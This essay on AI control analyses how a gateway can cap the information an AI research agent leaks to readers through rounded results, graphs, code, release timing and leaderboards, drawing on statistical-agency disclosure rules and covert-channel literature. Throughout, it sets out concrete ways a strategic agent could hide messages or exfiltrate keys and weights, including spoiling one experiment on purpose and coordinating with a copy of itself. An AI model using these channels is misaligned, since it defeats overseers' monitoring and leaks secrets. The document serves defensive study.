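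Getting every rounded number to match is harder in a table with many numbers. For 40 independent numbers to all match 90 percent of the time, each can mismatch only 0.26 percent of the time, which takes about 1,400 times as much data as a 10 percent mismatch rate for one number. According to *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024), later work extended the method to several averages at once. For a related problem, Impagliazzo and colleagues rounded a whole list of numbers together, using cells with a more complicated shape than a box. This needed less data but made the calculation slow.

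Like subtractive dither, the method doesn't reduce the maximum information that an agent can pass if it can write any value. The gateway should draw the offset only after the agent has submitted its results, because an agent that knew the boundaries could aim for them. If the results are reproducible, however, an agent can convey very little by choosing among honest runs. When two runs match 90 percent of the time, the choice between them carries at most 0.1 bits on average.

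### Recorded rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues dealt with the boundary problem by recording which way each number was rounded. They wanted an auditor to be able to check a company's training of a model even if the two used different types of GPU. Both sides calculate in 64 bits and round to 32 after each step to try to remove the differences between their GPUs' results.

Rounding alone failed because some values landed on opposite sides of a rounding boundary on the trainer's and auditor's GPUs, and the differences spread through the rest of the training. In the full method, the trainer logs one of three entries for each value: rounded down, rounded up, or ignore. The "ignore" entry is for values too far from a boundary for the two GPUs to round them differently. When the auditor's value is close to a boundary, the auditor copies the trainer's decision.

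With these logs, the auditor reproduced the trained models exactly on all three types of GPU. The tests used ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

The auditor had to make only about 25 corrections per training step for ResNet-50 and 21 for GPT-2, out of hundreds of millions of logged values. Coarser rounding reduced the number further. In the part of each ResNet-50 step that calculates the model's predictions, the average fell from 15 corrections to 6 when the researchers removed one bit of precision, and to 3 when they removed another. Each removed bit doubles Δ, which halves δ/Δ, so the corrections should roughly halve each time.

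The logs are large, though. Each entry has three possible values, so it takes at least 1.58 bits to store, and the researchers' format used 1.6. After compression, the log for GPT-2 took up 20 megabytes per training step. One pass through the training text, about 2,100 steps, would produce more than 40 gigabytes.

A dishonest trainer could also exploit the rounding decisions themselves. If the trainer knows which GPU the auditor has, it can find n values close enough to a boundary that the auditor would accept rounding in either direction, and so choose among 2^n different models. Srivastava and colleagues consider this a limited risk because every one of those models comes from the correct data and settings. That is a reasonable defence against planting a particular behaviour in the model, but a weaker one against a covert channel, because the choice of rounding directions can carry a message.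 If the number of corrections is a guide, one pass of GPT-2 training contains about 45,000 such decisions, which could carry about 45,000 bits.

A laboratory should therefore keep rounding logs inside the sealed environment, where an auditor can read them and report only whether the models match. The limit on how much hidden information the released numbers can carry stays the same, because the agent's rounding decisions can affect which permitted values appear but can't add new ones. If the gateway retrains the model and releases results from its own copy, it can make the rounding decisions itself and needs no log from the agent.

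### Recomputing a language model's answers

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, measured how much recomputation can limit a leak in a related setting, where a compromised server hides a model's weights in its ordinary answers to users. A trusted second server reruns the model on a random sample of the logged answers with the same seed.

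Fixing the seed removes most of the freedom in the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, reports that more than 98 percent of recomputed tokens matched exactly. Where they didn't, numerical noise usually left only two or three possible tokens. If 2 percent of positions allow three tokens each, the average capacity is about 0.03 bits per token, compared with roughly 16 bits for a free choice from the model's whole vocabulary.

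Rinberg and colleagues calculated the limit as for a tolerance on numbers, by adding up the logarithm of the number of accepted tokens at each position. They tested four open models on 500 prompts, with answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, which has 30 billion weights, the check left less than 0.5 percent of the original capacity, so stealing the weights undetected would take more than 200 times as long.

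The paper gives the false-positive rate for this result as below 0.01 in its summary but as 0.01 percent in its list of contributions. For 500-token answers, investigators would have to check up to five false alarms per answer on average at the first rate, and one per 20 answers at the second.

The limit also holds only if the logs are complete, the attacker cannot predict which answers the second server will check, and nobody on the compromised server can choose the seed. In the basic design, an answer may reach the user before the check finds a problem. A gateway for research results can be stricter, because it handles a few tables instead of millions of answers and can recompute all the scores before releasing any.

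### Checks that need the missing digits

Rounding also makes it harder for outsiders to notice mistakes and fabricated results. Some of the simplest checks need enough digits but no rerun. One is the GRIM test, which Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced for psychology papers. It uses the fact that an average of whole numbers can take only certain values.

Suppose a paper reports that 28 people gave an average rating of 3.47 on a whole-number scale. Their ratings must add up to a whole number, and a total of 97 gives an average of 3.46 while a total of 98 gives 3.50, so 3.47 is impossible. The cause could be a typing error, a missing answer or an invented result. If the paper had reported 3.5, this check would have missed the problem, because both possible averages round to 3.5.

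The same test works for accuracies, because a score on n questions has only n + 1 possible values. The table shows the share of wrong scores the test would catch if every reportable value from 0 to 100 percent were equally likely.

| Questions | Reported to 0.01 points | Reported to 0.1 points | Reported to 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 99.7% | 97% | 69% |
| 164 | 98% | 84% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0% | 0% |

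With whole percentages, the test is useless for any evaluation with 100 or more questions. For the 40 configurations, it would already be useless with one decimal place.

Rounding also hides other warning signs. If two configurations have the same average prediction error to ten digits, the setting meant to distinguish them probably had no effect, or someone copied a row by mistake. After rounding, a tie no longer points to either problem, because independent runs often round to the same value. Readers also can't precisely recalculate a reported test statistic from the rounded averages and standard deviations beside it.

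The gateway should therefore run these checks itself before it rounds. It has the unrounded results and the number of questions, so it can reject impossible scores, flag exact duplicates and recalculate the statistics. Outsiders then have to trust the gateway for checks they could otherwise have done themselves. This is a loss, especially if the same laboratory runs both the agent and the gateway.

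Keeping the unrounded table inside the environment reduces that loss, because an independent auditor can examine it later. The gateway can also publish a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the stored table. But a hash of the figures alone could let a reader undo the rounding. If a single score on 1,000 questions is reported as 70 percent, a reader could hash each of the ten scores that round to 70 and see which one matches. To prevent this, the gateway should generate a long random number, add it to the table before hashing, and reveal it only to the auditor.

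## What do secure research data centres already require?

Statistical agencies have run something close to a gateway for years. At a secure research data centre, outside researchers analyse confidential records on an agency's computers, and only results the agency has reviewed may leave. The US Census Bureau and its partner institutions run a network of these centres, the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. The Bureau's handbook for them, *The Researcher Handbook* (2026), describes working conditions similar to those of a sealed AI environment. Researchers use terminals without hard drives, have no email or internet access, and may not remove even handwritten notes. Bureau staff examine every result and email the approved ones to the researchers.

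The Bureau's rules, however, are meant to stop readers from learning facts about any one of the people and businesses that answer its surveys, because it has promised them confidentiality. The rules weren't designed to stop a researcher from hiding a message in a table. A researcher could also memorise a few numbers and walk out. The Bureau relies on the law to deter deliberate leaks. Researchers are sworn in, and disclosing confidential information can bring a fine of up to $250,000 and five years in prison. The threat of prison doesn't apply to an AI agent, although an agent also can't walk out of the building.

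### The Census Bureau's rules

The detailed rules are in the Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023). Version 4.0, from September 2023, appears to be current, since the 2026 handbook still refers researchers to this document. The main rounding rules already appear in a memo by the Census Bureau (2018).

Means, regression coefficients, standard errors, test statistics and most other estimates must have four significant digits, as in 1,234,000 or 0.0001234. Extra zeros after the decimal point are not allowed, so 1,234.00 fails review. The same ban would be useful at a gateway. Researchers who need more digits, for example in a simulation study, can ask the Bureau's Disclosure Review Board for an exemption.

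Coarser rounding applies to unweighted counts, the actual numbers of people, households or firms in an analysis.

| Count | Reported as |
|---|---|
| Below 15 | "N < 15" |
| 15 to 99 | nearest 10 |
| 100 to 999 | nearest 50 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | nearest 100 |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | nearest 500 |
| 100,000 to 999,999 | nearest 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 or more | four significant digits |

The steps make it harder to isolate a small group by subtracting one count from another. In one of the Bureau's examples, a sample has 1,270 observations and a subset has 750, so exact counts would show that the remainder has 520. The rounded counts are 1,300 and 750, so a reader can tell only that the remainder has between 476 and 624.

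For a proportion, the number of digits depends on the denominator. The table applies this rule to test accuracies near 70 percent, counting questions instead of people.

| Denominator | Significant digits | Rounding unit | Added variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 100 | 1 | 10 points | up to about 40% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 2 | 1 point | up to 4% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 3 | 0.1 points | up to 0.4% |
| Above 10,000 | 4 | 0.01 points | 0.04% at 100,000 questions |

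This roughly matches the rounding unit to the sampling error and needs only the number of questions. For the 40 configurations tested on 1,000 questions, it means rounding to whole percentage points. It is too coarse for a test with 100 questions, because the rounding unit is more than twice the standard error.

Researchers may instead round the numerator and denominator as counts and report their ratio to four digits. A model with 730 correct answers out of 1,000 scores 73 percent under the first method. Under the second, 730 rounds to 750 and the score is 75 percent. The Bureau asks researchers to state which method they used when the two give different results, but a sender who can choose the method for each score can pass up to one extra bit each time they differ. A gateway should therefore allow only one method.

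Researchers can also release only the sign and statistical significance of a result, such as "+\*\*" for a positive effect that is significant at a certain level. The Bureau reviews tables of this kind faster and recommends them for secondary results. But it reviews vaguer statements, such as "the results are similar", as if the researcher had asked to release the numbers themselves.

### Limits on the number of results

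The Bureau also limits how many results can leave without a higher level of review, because someone with enough statistics from one sample may be able to reconstruct the individual records. A disclosure officer can approve up to 5,000 estimates from the same sample or closely related ones. Larger requests go to the Disclosure Review Board, as does any request with fewer than 30 people, households or firms in the sample for each estimate.

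A coefficient and its standard error count as one estimate, and a second standard error for the same coefficient counts as half. Each data point in a graph counts as one. If a researcher releases a result and later corrects a coding error, both versions count. Figures that readers could derive from other released numbers don't count. This rule also works for limiting covert channels, because derived figures can't carry extra information if the reviewer checks the arithmetic.

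Splitting a large request into several small ones doesn't get around the Bureau's limits, because the Bureau adds up the estimates across requests. If researchers try this, or try to evade the limits by altering samples slightly or adding larger ones, the Bureau at least treats everything as a single collection and sends it to the board, and it may reject the output. A gateway needs the same running total, since ten tables can carry ten times as much hidden information as one.

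### What the rules would let through

If a sender could choose every digit, a number with four significant digits could carry 13.1 bits, because nine possible first digits and ten possibilities for each of the others make 9,000 combinations. An estimate and its standard error could together carry 26.3 bits, so 5,000 such pairs could carry about 131,000 bits, or 16 kilobytes. This is about five pages of plain text and nearly 500 times the ceiling for the 40 accuracies in whole points.

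Including signs and exponents would bring the total to about 21 kilobytes, if every estimate could be positive or negative and every number could have any of ten exponents. The same 10,000 numbers would take up 80 kilobytes in the usual 64-bit format, so the four-digit rule removes only about three quarters of the space.

| Type of result | Bits per result | 5,000 results |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate and standard error, 64-bit format | 128 | 80 kilobytes |
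| Estimate and standard error, four digits each | 26.3 | 16 kilobytes |
| Estimate with three digits, standard error with two | 16.3 | 10 kilobytes |
| Count up to 1 million, rounded in steps | 10.2 | 6.4 kilobytes |
| Sign and significance | 3 | 1.9 kilobytes |

The second and third rows leave out signs and exponents. The last row assumes two signs and four levels of significance, which gives eight possible entries.

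Four digits are far more than most estimates need. If a coefficient is 2.341 with a standard error of 0.5672, the coefficient's rounding unit is less than a five-hundredth of the standard error. Reporting 2.34 and 0.57 instead removes 10 bits and adds less than 0.01 percent to the coefficient's variance. The Bureau has little reason to require fewer digits, because the fourth digit of a coefficient from a large sample reveals almost nothing about any one person.

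For samples of fewer than 150,000 people, the 30-to-1 rule is stricter than the limit of 5,000 estimates. A sample of 1,000 people allows 33 estimates without board review, which can carry about 870 bits in their digits. By the same rule, a table of 40 accuracies from 1,000 questions would go to the board, because it has only 25 questions per result. The board can approve requests that exceed either limit.

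Sign-and-significance tables have no fixed limit. They generally don't count towards the limit of 5,000 estimates, and the disclosure officer decides when there are too many. This exemption makes sense for protecting people, since a sign and a few stars reveal very little about anyone. But about 44,000 entries could carry the same 16 kilobytes as the estimates, so a gateway would have to count each entry as 3 bits.

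The rules leave a much larger gap for graphs. The Bureau accepts image files and suggests a resolution of at most 300 dots per inch. At that resolution, a 3-by-5-inch figure has 1.35 million pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, the image could carry 169 kilobytes, ten times as much as the digits of all 5,000 estimates. The Bureau counts a curve with 40 data points as 40 estimates, regardless of how many pixels the image has. For most figures, it prefers to release the numbers as a table and have the graph drawn outside, which also works for a gateway. Northern Ireland's health data service gives similar advice in HBS's *Researcher Output Checking Procedures* (2026). When a graph has to leave, the service requires a flat file with no embedded data.

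Researchers can also take out their programs, and requests for this have grown because more journals want the code behind published results. Reviewers look for anything that reveals the data, such as sample sizes or identifiers, and advise researchers to keep comments to a minimum. But a program with 400 lines of 40 characters takes up 16 kilobytes, and its author can choose the variable names and the order of many of the lines. A gateway that limits numbers to a few hundred bits therefore can't also release code written by the agent without defeating that limit.

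Reviewers concentrate on the sample behind each number. The Census Bureau tells researchers to think of disclosure analysis as "essentially about samples". A result can pass if it comes from enough people or firms and, for business data, if no one or two firms dominate it. A coefficient of 2.341 therefore passes as easily as one of 2.347. Researchers must also supply the programs and logs needed to reproduce their results. A suspicious reviewer could use these to check which coefficient is correct, whereas a gateway would have to check every result this way.

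### Health data in Britain

OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on health records, sets out its rounding rules in *Applying statistical disclosure control*. Researchers must remove every count of 7 or less, then round the rest to the nearest 5. They must calculate totals from the rounded counts, so that the totals reveal nothing more than those counts do.

The order of removing and rounding counts matters, and so does the threshold for removal. OpenSAFELY used to remove counts of 5 or less, then round the rest to the nearest 5. A published 5 could therefore only be a 6 or a 7, while every other published number could stand for five different counts. According to OpenSAFELY's *Updated output checking processes*, raising the threshold to 7 gave all counts the same protection. The platform covers so many patients that the rounding has had little effect on how people interpret most results.

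The table compares how many bits a single count can carry under the two sets of rules, assuming a sender can choose any count up to the maximum.

| Largest possible count | Exact | OpenSAFELY | Census Bureau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7 bits | 4.4 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 7.7 bits | 4.8 bits |
| 10,000 | 13.3 bits | 11.0 bits | 6.9 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits | 17.6 bits | 10.2 bits |

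Rounding to the nearest 5 removes about 2.3 bits whatever the size of the count. The Bureau's rounding steps grow with the count and remove about half the bits. They are the better model for a gateway, because the last digits of a large count rarely matter to the reader.

OpenSAFELY recommends "midpoint 6" rounding for rates, where it is important to distinguish zero from a small number. Zero stays zero, counts from 1 to 6 become 3, counts from 7 to 12 become 9, and so on. The numbers from 1 to 6 average 3.5, so the reported counts are about half a person too low on average, although OpenSAFELY calls the method unbiased. Ties cause the same bias in test scores when a step contains an even number of possible values, and rounding to the nearest 5 avoids it.

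OpenSAFELY also uses rounding to protect people when researchers repeat a report. If a count rises from 12 to 13 between two exact reports, readers can see that one patient has been added. Rounding usually hides such small increases, so OpenSAFELY concludes that its checkers don't need to compare the two versions. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because an increase from 12 to 13 changes the published number from 10 to 15, and a reader who knows that only one patient joined can then work out both exact counts. One in five increases of a single patient crosses a rounding boundary like this.

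Regression coefficients and test statistics get much less attention than counts, because OpenSAFELY considers them generally safe for patients. They need more attention than counts when the concern is a covert channel, because a coefficient printed in full can carry about 50 bits in its digits, far more than any rounded count in a typical table.

People check all of this by hand. OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Outputs Policy* requires two trained checkers to review every output independently, and bars requests that are "excessive in size", without giving a number. The workload was manageable when the Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reported on 84 projects. The median project had made two requests, and the service aimed to review each one within seven days. The US centres tell researchers to allow at least six weeks. An AI agent that produces several tables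 a day would quickly overwhelm either system, so a gateway has to apply most of its rules automatically and send only the exceptions to human reviewers.

### The order against added noise

In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (Order DAO 216-26) barred the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to any statistical product. The order instead makes "coarsening", which includes rounding, combining groups and reporting ranges, the preferred way to protect confidentiality. The agencies may withhold figures only as a last resort.

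The Census Bureau had been planning to use noise instead of rounding to protect population counts in the smallest areas. According to its *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program*, a working group had compared ten methods, including rounding, and chosen noise with a mathematical privacy guarantee.

The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, last revised in August 2026, attributes the change to concerns that noise had made the published statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. Kristen Eichamer, a Commerce Department spokesperson, similarly said in Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* that "indiscriminate use" of noise had undermined confidence in the department's statistics, but she did not respond when asked for examples.

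Another argument is that users can see coarsening and allow for it more easily than noise. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, reports this argument from a public meeting with the Bureau's leaders. Rounding has the same advantage at a gateway, because a reader who knows the rounding unit knows the largest possible rounding error in every number.

Critics replied that the order would force the agencies to publish less. The PAA (2026), which represents population researchers, and four other organisations predicted in a joint statement that the result would be less privacy, less usable data or both. The APDU (2026), an association of data users, warned that statistics for neighbourhoods and rural communities could lose much of their value. John Abowd, a former chief scientist at the Bureau, told the US broadcaster NPR (republished by Montana Public Radio) that the Bureau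 would have to completely redesign the 2030 data used to draw voting districts. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick) also includes an objection about who should decide. Several people at the same meeting argued that the government may choose to put accuracy first, but that agency experts should choose the method.

The critics' prediction seems right for small areas. A rounding unit large enough to hide a few people in a village also hides most of what the village's statistics could show, and the Bureau accepts that coarsening can reduce the detail it publishes for small populations. The first 2025 results from the American Community Survey, the Bureau's main annual household survey, also came out about six weeks late, and the next set had no release date, according to Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo*.

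The ban oddly exempts random rounding, which adds more error on average than plain rounding to the same unit. Jarosz and colleagues report that the Bureau allows it because it leaves the underlying records intact. Hart adds that each use needs approval from an internal committee and that the Bureau can't use it at all for the 2030 Census.

The dispute is about how much detail the public should get about small groups of people. It gives little reason to choose one method over the other for a gateway, because noise and plain rounding differ by only about a quarter of a bit per number as limits on a covert channel.

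The order also leaves most work at the research data centres alone. The Census Bureau says that outside researchers may still use other methods if their reports carry a disclaimer that the views are their own. The order doesn't mention researchers, so this exemption depends on how the Bureau reads the word "disseminated". Jarosz and colleagues understood that it also covers research by the Bureau's own staff, whereas Hart notes that the Bureau was still reviewing joint projects. The 2023 rules therefore still seem to apply to outside researchers. Under one of those rules, researchers who use approved noise don't have to round their results. That rule would be risky at a gateway, because if the agent's own program generated the noise, the agent could choose every digit.

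## How few bits are few enough?

A table of 40 accuracies rounded to whole percentage points can carry up to 266 bits, which is enough for a 256-bit encryption key but far too few for the weights of a language model. Whether a limit is low enough depends on what the agent might want to send and how many tables the recipient sees.

The table below compares four messages with three limits from earlier sections. The limit is 266 bits if the agent can write any whole percentage, 104 if its accuracies must look honest, and 34 if it can only choose between two honest runs for each row. The short text has 100 characters at five bits each.

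| Message | Size | Tables needed at 266 bits | At 104 bits | At 34 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Short text | 500 bits | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| Model weights, 1 terabyte | 8 trillion bits | 30 billion | 77 billion | 235 billion |

At ten tables a day, sending the weights would take more than 8 million years even under the loosest limit. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out that weights might be much easier to secure than emails or source code because they are extremely large. For a 1-terabyte model on a server that sends out about a terabyte a day, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that their check would lengthen the theft from about one day to more than 200. If a leak takes months or years, the model may be obsolete before the thief has all of it.

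A key, by contrast, can be useful before all of it arrives, because the recipient can guess the missing bits. Two honest-looking tables could reveal 208 bits of a 256-bit key, leaving 48 unknown. A computer that tests a billion keys per second could try all 2^48 possibilities in about three days. A limit meant to protect such a key should therefore leave at least 128 bits unknown, which is far too many to guess. Keeping keys out of the agent's environment is safer still.

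### Small exports add up

The bits in successive tables add up, even if each table depends on the ones before it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed the same for a series of analyses in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015).

One 266-bit table every workday adds up to 1,330 bits a week and about 8 kilobytes a year, half of the 16 kilobytes that the Census Bureau's rules would let through. Even one bit per workday is enough to send a 256-bit key in about a year. A limit that resets every week therefore can't protect a secret that stays valid for a year. The count has to run for as long as the secret is useful, and the count for a key can restart only when the laboratory replaces that key.

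The gateway also has to count bits per reader, not per agent or project. Suppose four agents can all read the same key, and each may send 64 bits. One person who receives all four tables could get 256 bits, enough for the whole key. Readers who might pool their tables should count as one reader, and a published table should count towards everyone's total.

The timing of releases needs a limit too. If the agent decides each day whether to submit a table, that decision can carry up to one bit a day, whatever the table contains. A fixed release schedule removes this choice.

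### Bandwidth limits of the 1980s and 1990s

The US Defense Department published numerical limits for covert channels in its 1985 criteria for secure computer systems, usually called the Orange Book. One section, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, classed rates above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It called channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, and recommended that systems be able to log the use of any channel faster than 1 bit every ten seconds.

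These limits are much too loose for a gateway. At 1 bit per second, a 256-bit key leaks in just over four minutes. A gateway would have to release 325 tables of 266 bits every day to reach that rate. Ten such tables a day average 0.03 bits per second, below even the threshold for logging.

*The Rainbow Books*, a collection of the government's security guides, includes a later guide on covert channels, NCSC-TG-030 (1993). It admits that no specific policy justified the figures of 0.1 and 1 bit per second, and advises each site to set limits according to its own threats. Two examples show how far apart those limits can be:

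- A system processes up to 10,000 satellite images of about 2 million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2 percent of the total, so the guide treats that rate as acceptable.
- Another system generates 64-bit keys that last for an eight-hour session. At 0.1 bits per second, a key leaks in less than 11 minutes. The guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which a key takes at least eight hours.

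The two limits differ by a factor of five million. The first assumes that the harm is proportional to the share of images leaked. The guide notes an exception for cases where the source of the images is more sensitive than the images, when trusted software may have to handle the source information separately. It also advises analysts to consider several channels together, although the Orange Book didn't require this. NIST's *SC-31*, a more recent US security control, calls for organisations to estimate the maximum bandwidth of their covert channels but sets no fixed limit.

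Limits on the average rate can also miss short messages. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe a channel whose first bit takes one unit of time and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Its long-run capacity is zero, yet it delivers four bits in 15 units without error. They propose a "small message criterion", which states how many bits may leak, in what time and with what accuracy. *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* likewise separates systems that a small, fixed amount of leaked information can compromise from those that fail only when information leaks at a high, continuous rate. For a laboratory worried about short secrets, a cap on total bits is therefore better than a cap on the average rate.

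### Leaderboards: a limit that does bound the harm

Machine-learning competitions show how a limit on bits can limit harm. The organisers score every submission on a hidden test set and publish the scores on a leaderboard. Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers, and competitors can use this to fit their models to those particular questions. This overfitting raises their scores without making the models any better on new questions. The harm is the gap between a model's score and its true accuracy.

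For a model chosen before anyone has seen a score, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its score on n independent questions is off by more than ε. The chance is at most

2 exp(−2nε²).

Now suppose the competitor receives b bits of feedback before choosing a final model. There are at most 2^b possible messages, and the competitor's method turns each message into one model, so there are at most 2^b possible final models. The chance that any of them has a score off by more than ε is at most the sum of their separate chances, 2^b × 2 exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to β, the accepted chance that the bound fails, and solving for ε gives

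ε = √((b ln 2 + ln(2/β)) / (2n)).

The table uses 10,000 questions and a β of 0.05.

| Bits of feedback | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 18.7 |

The bound holds however cleverly the competitor uses the feedback. A single bit does little damage here because a competitor needs information about many answers to inflate a score badly. Organisers can also compensate for extra feedback by using a larger test set, since quadrupling the number of questions halves the error.

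### The Ladder

Rounding scores is not enough if competitors can submit as often as they like. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that a competitor can submit k sets of random guesses, combine the ones that scored well, and gain a false advantage that grows as √(k/n), where n is the number of test questions. Kaggle, the competition platform studied in the paper, rounded scores to 0.00001 at the time, but even rounding to 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 questions, doesn't prevent this attack. It reduces each score from about 12 bits to 6, but a thousand scores can still carry 6,000 bits.

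Their solution, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the best previous one by more than a fixed step η. It rounds the new score to a multiple of η. Otherwise, it repeats the old best score. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, there can be only about 1/η improvements. To describe everything the leaderboard has published, one needs to list only which submissions produced an improvement and what the new scores were. For k submissions, this takes at most

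(1/η + 2) log₂(4k/η) bits.

With a step of 5 points and 1,000 submissions, the Ladder can release at most 358 bits, while publishing every score to the nearest 5 points could release about 4,400. With a million submissions, the Ladder's limit rises only to 578 bits, compared with 4.4 million for publishing every score. If the organisers choose the step well, the Ladder's largest error is roughly proportional to the cube root of log(k)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples.

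The Ladder also worked well on real data. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest and got nearly the same rankings as the original contest, with no statistically significant differences. In that test, the program set the step automatically and published scores to a precision of 1/n. According to Blum and Hardt, the precision of a score matters less than how often the leaderboard releases a new one.

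A gateway could apply the same rule to a long series of results. The number of possible outputs doesn't depend on who is sending the information, so an agent that submitted 1,000 results under these settings could send at most 358 bits. But readers would see only the improvements, which may be acceptable in a search for the best configuration but not when they need to compare all 40.

Later work found cases where the Ladder protects less well. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) showed that if one competitor holds M accounts, the test set must be about M times as large. This is another reason to count every release that one reader can see.

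*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards with several criteria, where many more submissions can be the best under some weighting. In the worst case, the number of test questions needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it is on the order of √k instead of log k. Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. When the leaderboard published only new records in the overall score, the resulting model came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49 percent of trials. That rose to 95 percent when the leaderboard published the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks. A gateway that released a row whenever any column improved would have a similar weakness.

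Deliberate attacks like these are much more damaging than ordinary use. Allouah and Duchi cite an analysis of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little sign of severe overfitting. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that the top score was more than 1 point too high on 7 of 14 language-model benchmarks, and at most 3.9 points too high on any of them. Selection alone can produce even that excess, without any feedback.

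### When one bit is enough

Schroeder de Witt argues that a limit on bits may fail to limit harm when the sender and the recipient can both reason strategically. They share enough knowledge about the world that each can work out which fact in the confidential data would do the most damage. They can therefore agree on the question without using the channel, and use it only to send the answer. If the question is whether a person has a certain diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan, the answer takes one bit, which is less than Lampson was willing to leave in a bill.

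He concludes that a capacity limit still bounds harm if at least one of three conditions holds:

1. The sender isn't strategic, so it has no reason to prefer the most damaging fact.
2. The sender and recipient don't share enough knowledge to settle on the same damaging fact.
3. The residual capacity is lower than the entropy of the most damaging fact they could settle on.

A gateway's designer can't rely on the first condition, because the gateway exists in case the agent is strategic. The second is hard to prove, especially if the recipient is a copy of the same model. Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models reliably converged on the same conventions in coordination games. He also mentions preliminary evidence that their success depends on shared material and repeated contact, so the second condition may sometimes hold.

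The third condition is easy to meet for model weights and nearly impossible to meet for a yes-or-no fact. If both answers are equally likely, the capacity has to be below 1 bit to block the fact. If "yes" has a probability of only 1 percent, the entropy is 0.08 bits and the capacity has to be below that, so a warning of a rare event is even harder to block. An agent that does any useful research can probably send that much, for instance by doing one experiment badly on purpose.

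A theorem by Dwork and colleagues lets us compare large and small secrets directly. Suppose any plan the recipient could fix in advance, without a message, causes the harm with probability at most p. With b bits from the agent, the probability is at most 2^b × p. The leaderboard bound is one application of this rule.

| What the recipient has to guess | Chance without a message | Limit with 10 bits | Limit with 100 bits |
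|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no fact | 1 in 2 | none | none |
| A six-digit code | 1 in a million | about 1 in 1,000 | none |
| A 256-bit key, in one attempt | 1 in 2^256 | 1 in 2^246 | 1 in 2^156 |

Schroeder de Witt's argument therefore holds for yes-or-no facts and prearranged signals, but not for large secrets. He accepts that ordinary capacity reduction is often enough when the harm is spread over many bits. In the leaderboard example, a model chosen without feedback has about a 1 in 10^31 chance of a score that is wrong by 6 points, so even 100 bits leave a useful guarantee. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, reach a similar conclusion about leaks through a language model's answers. Very low rates may slow the theft of weights enough, but they don't protect small secrets.

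One bit can only choose between two actions the recipient can already take. For short signals, a laboratory can therefore do more by restricting those actions than by rounding more coarsely. If the recipient is a second AI agent, for example, the laboratory can require human approval before that agent does anything damaging. It can also hold every table until a fixed date, by which time a signal to act immediately may be useless.
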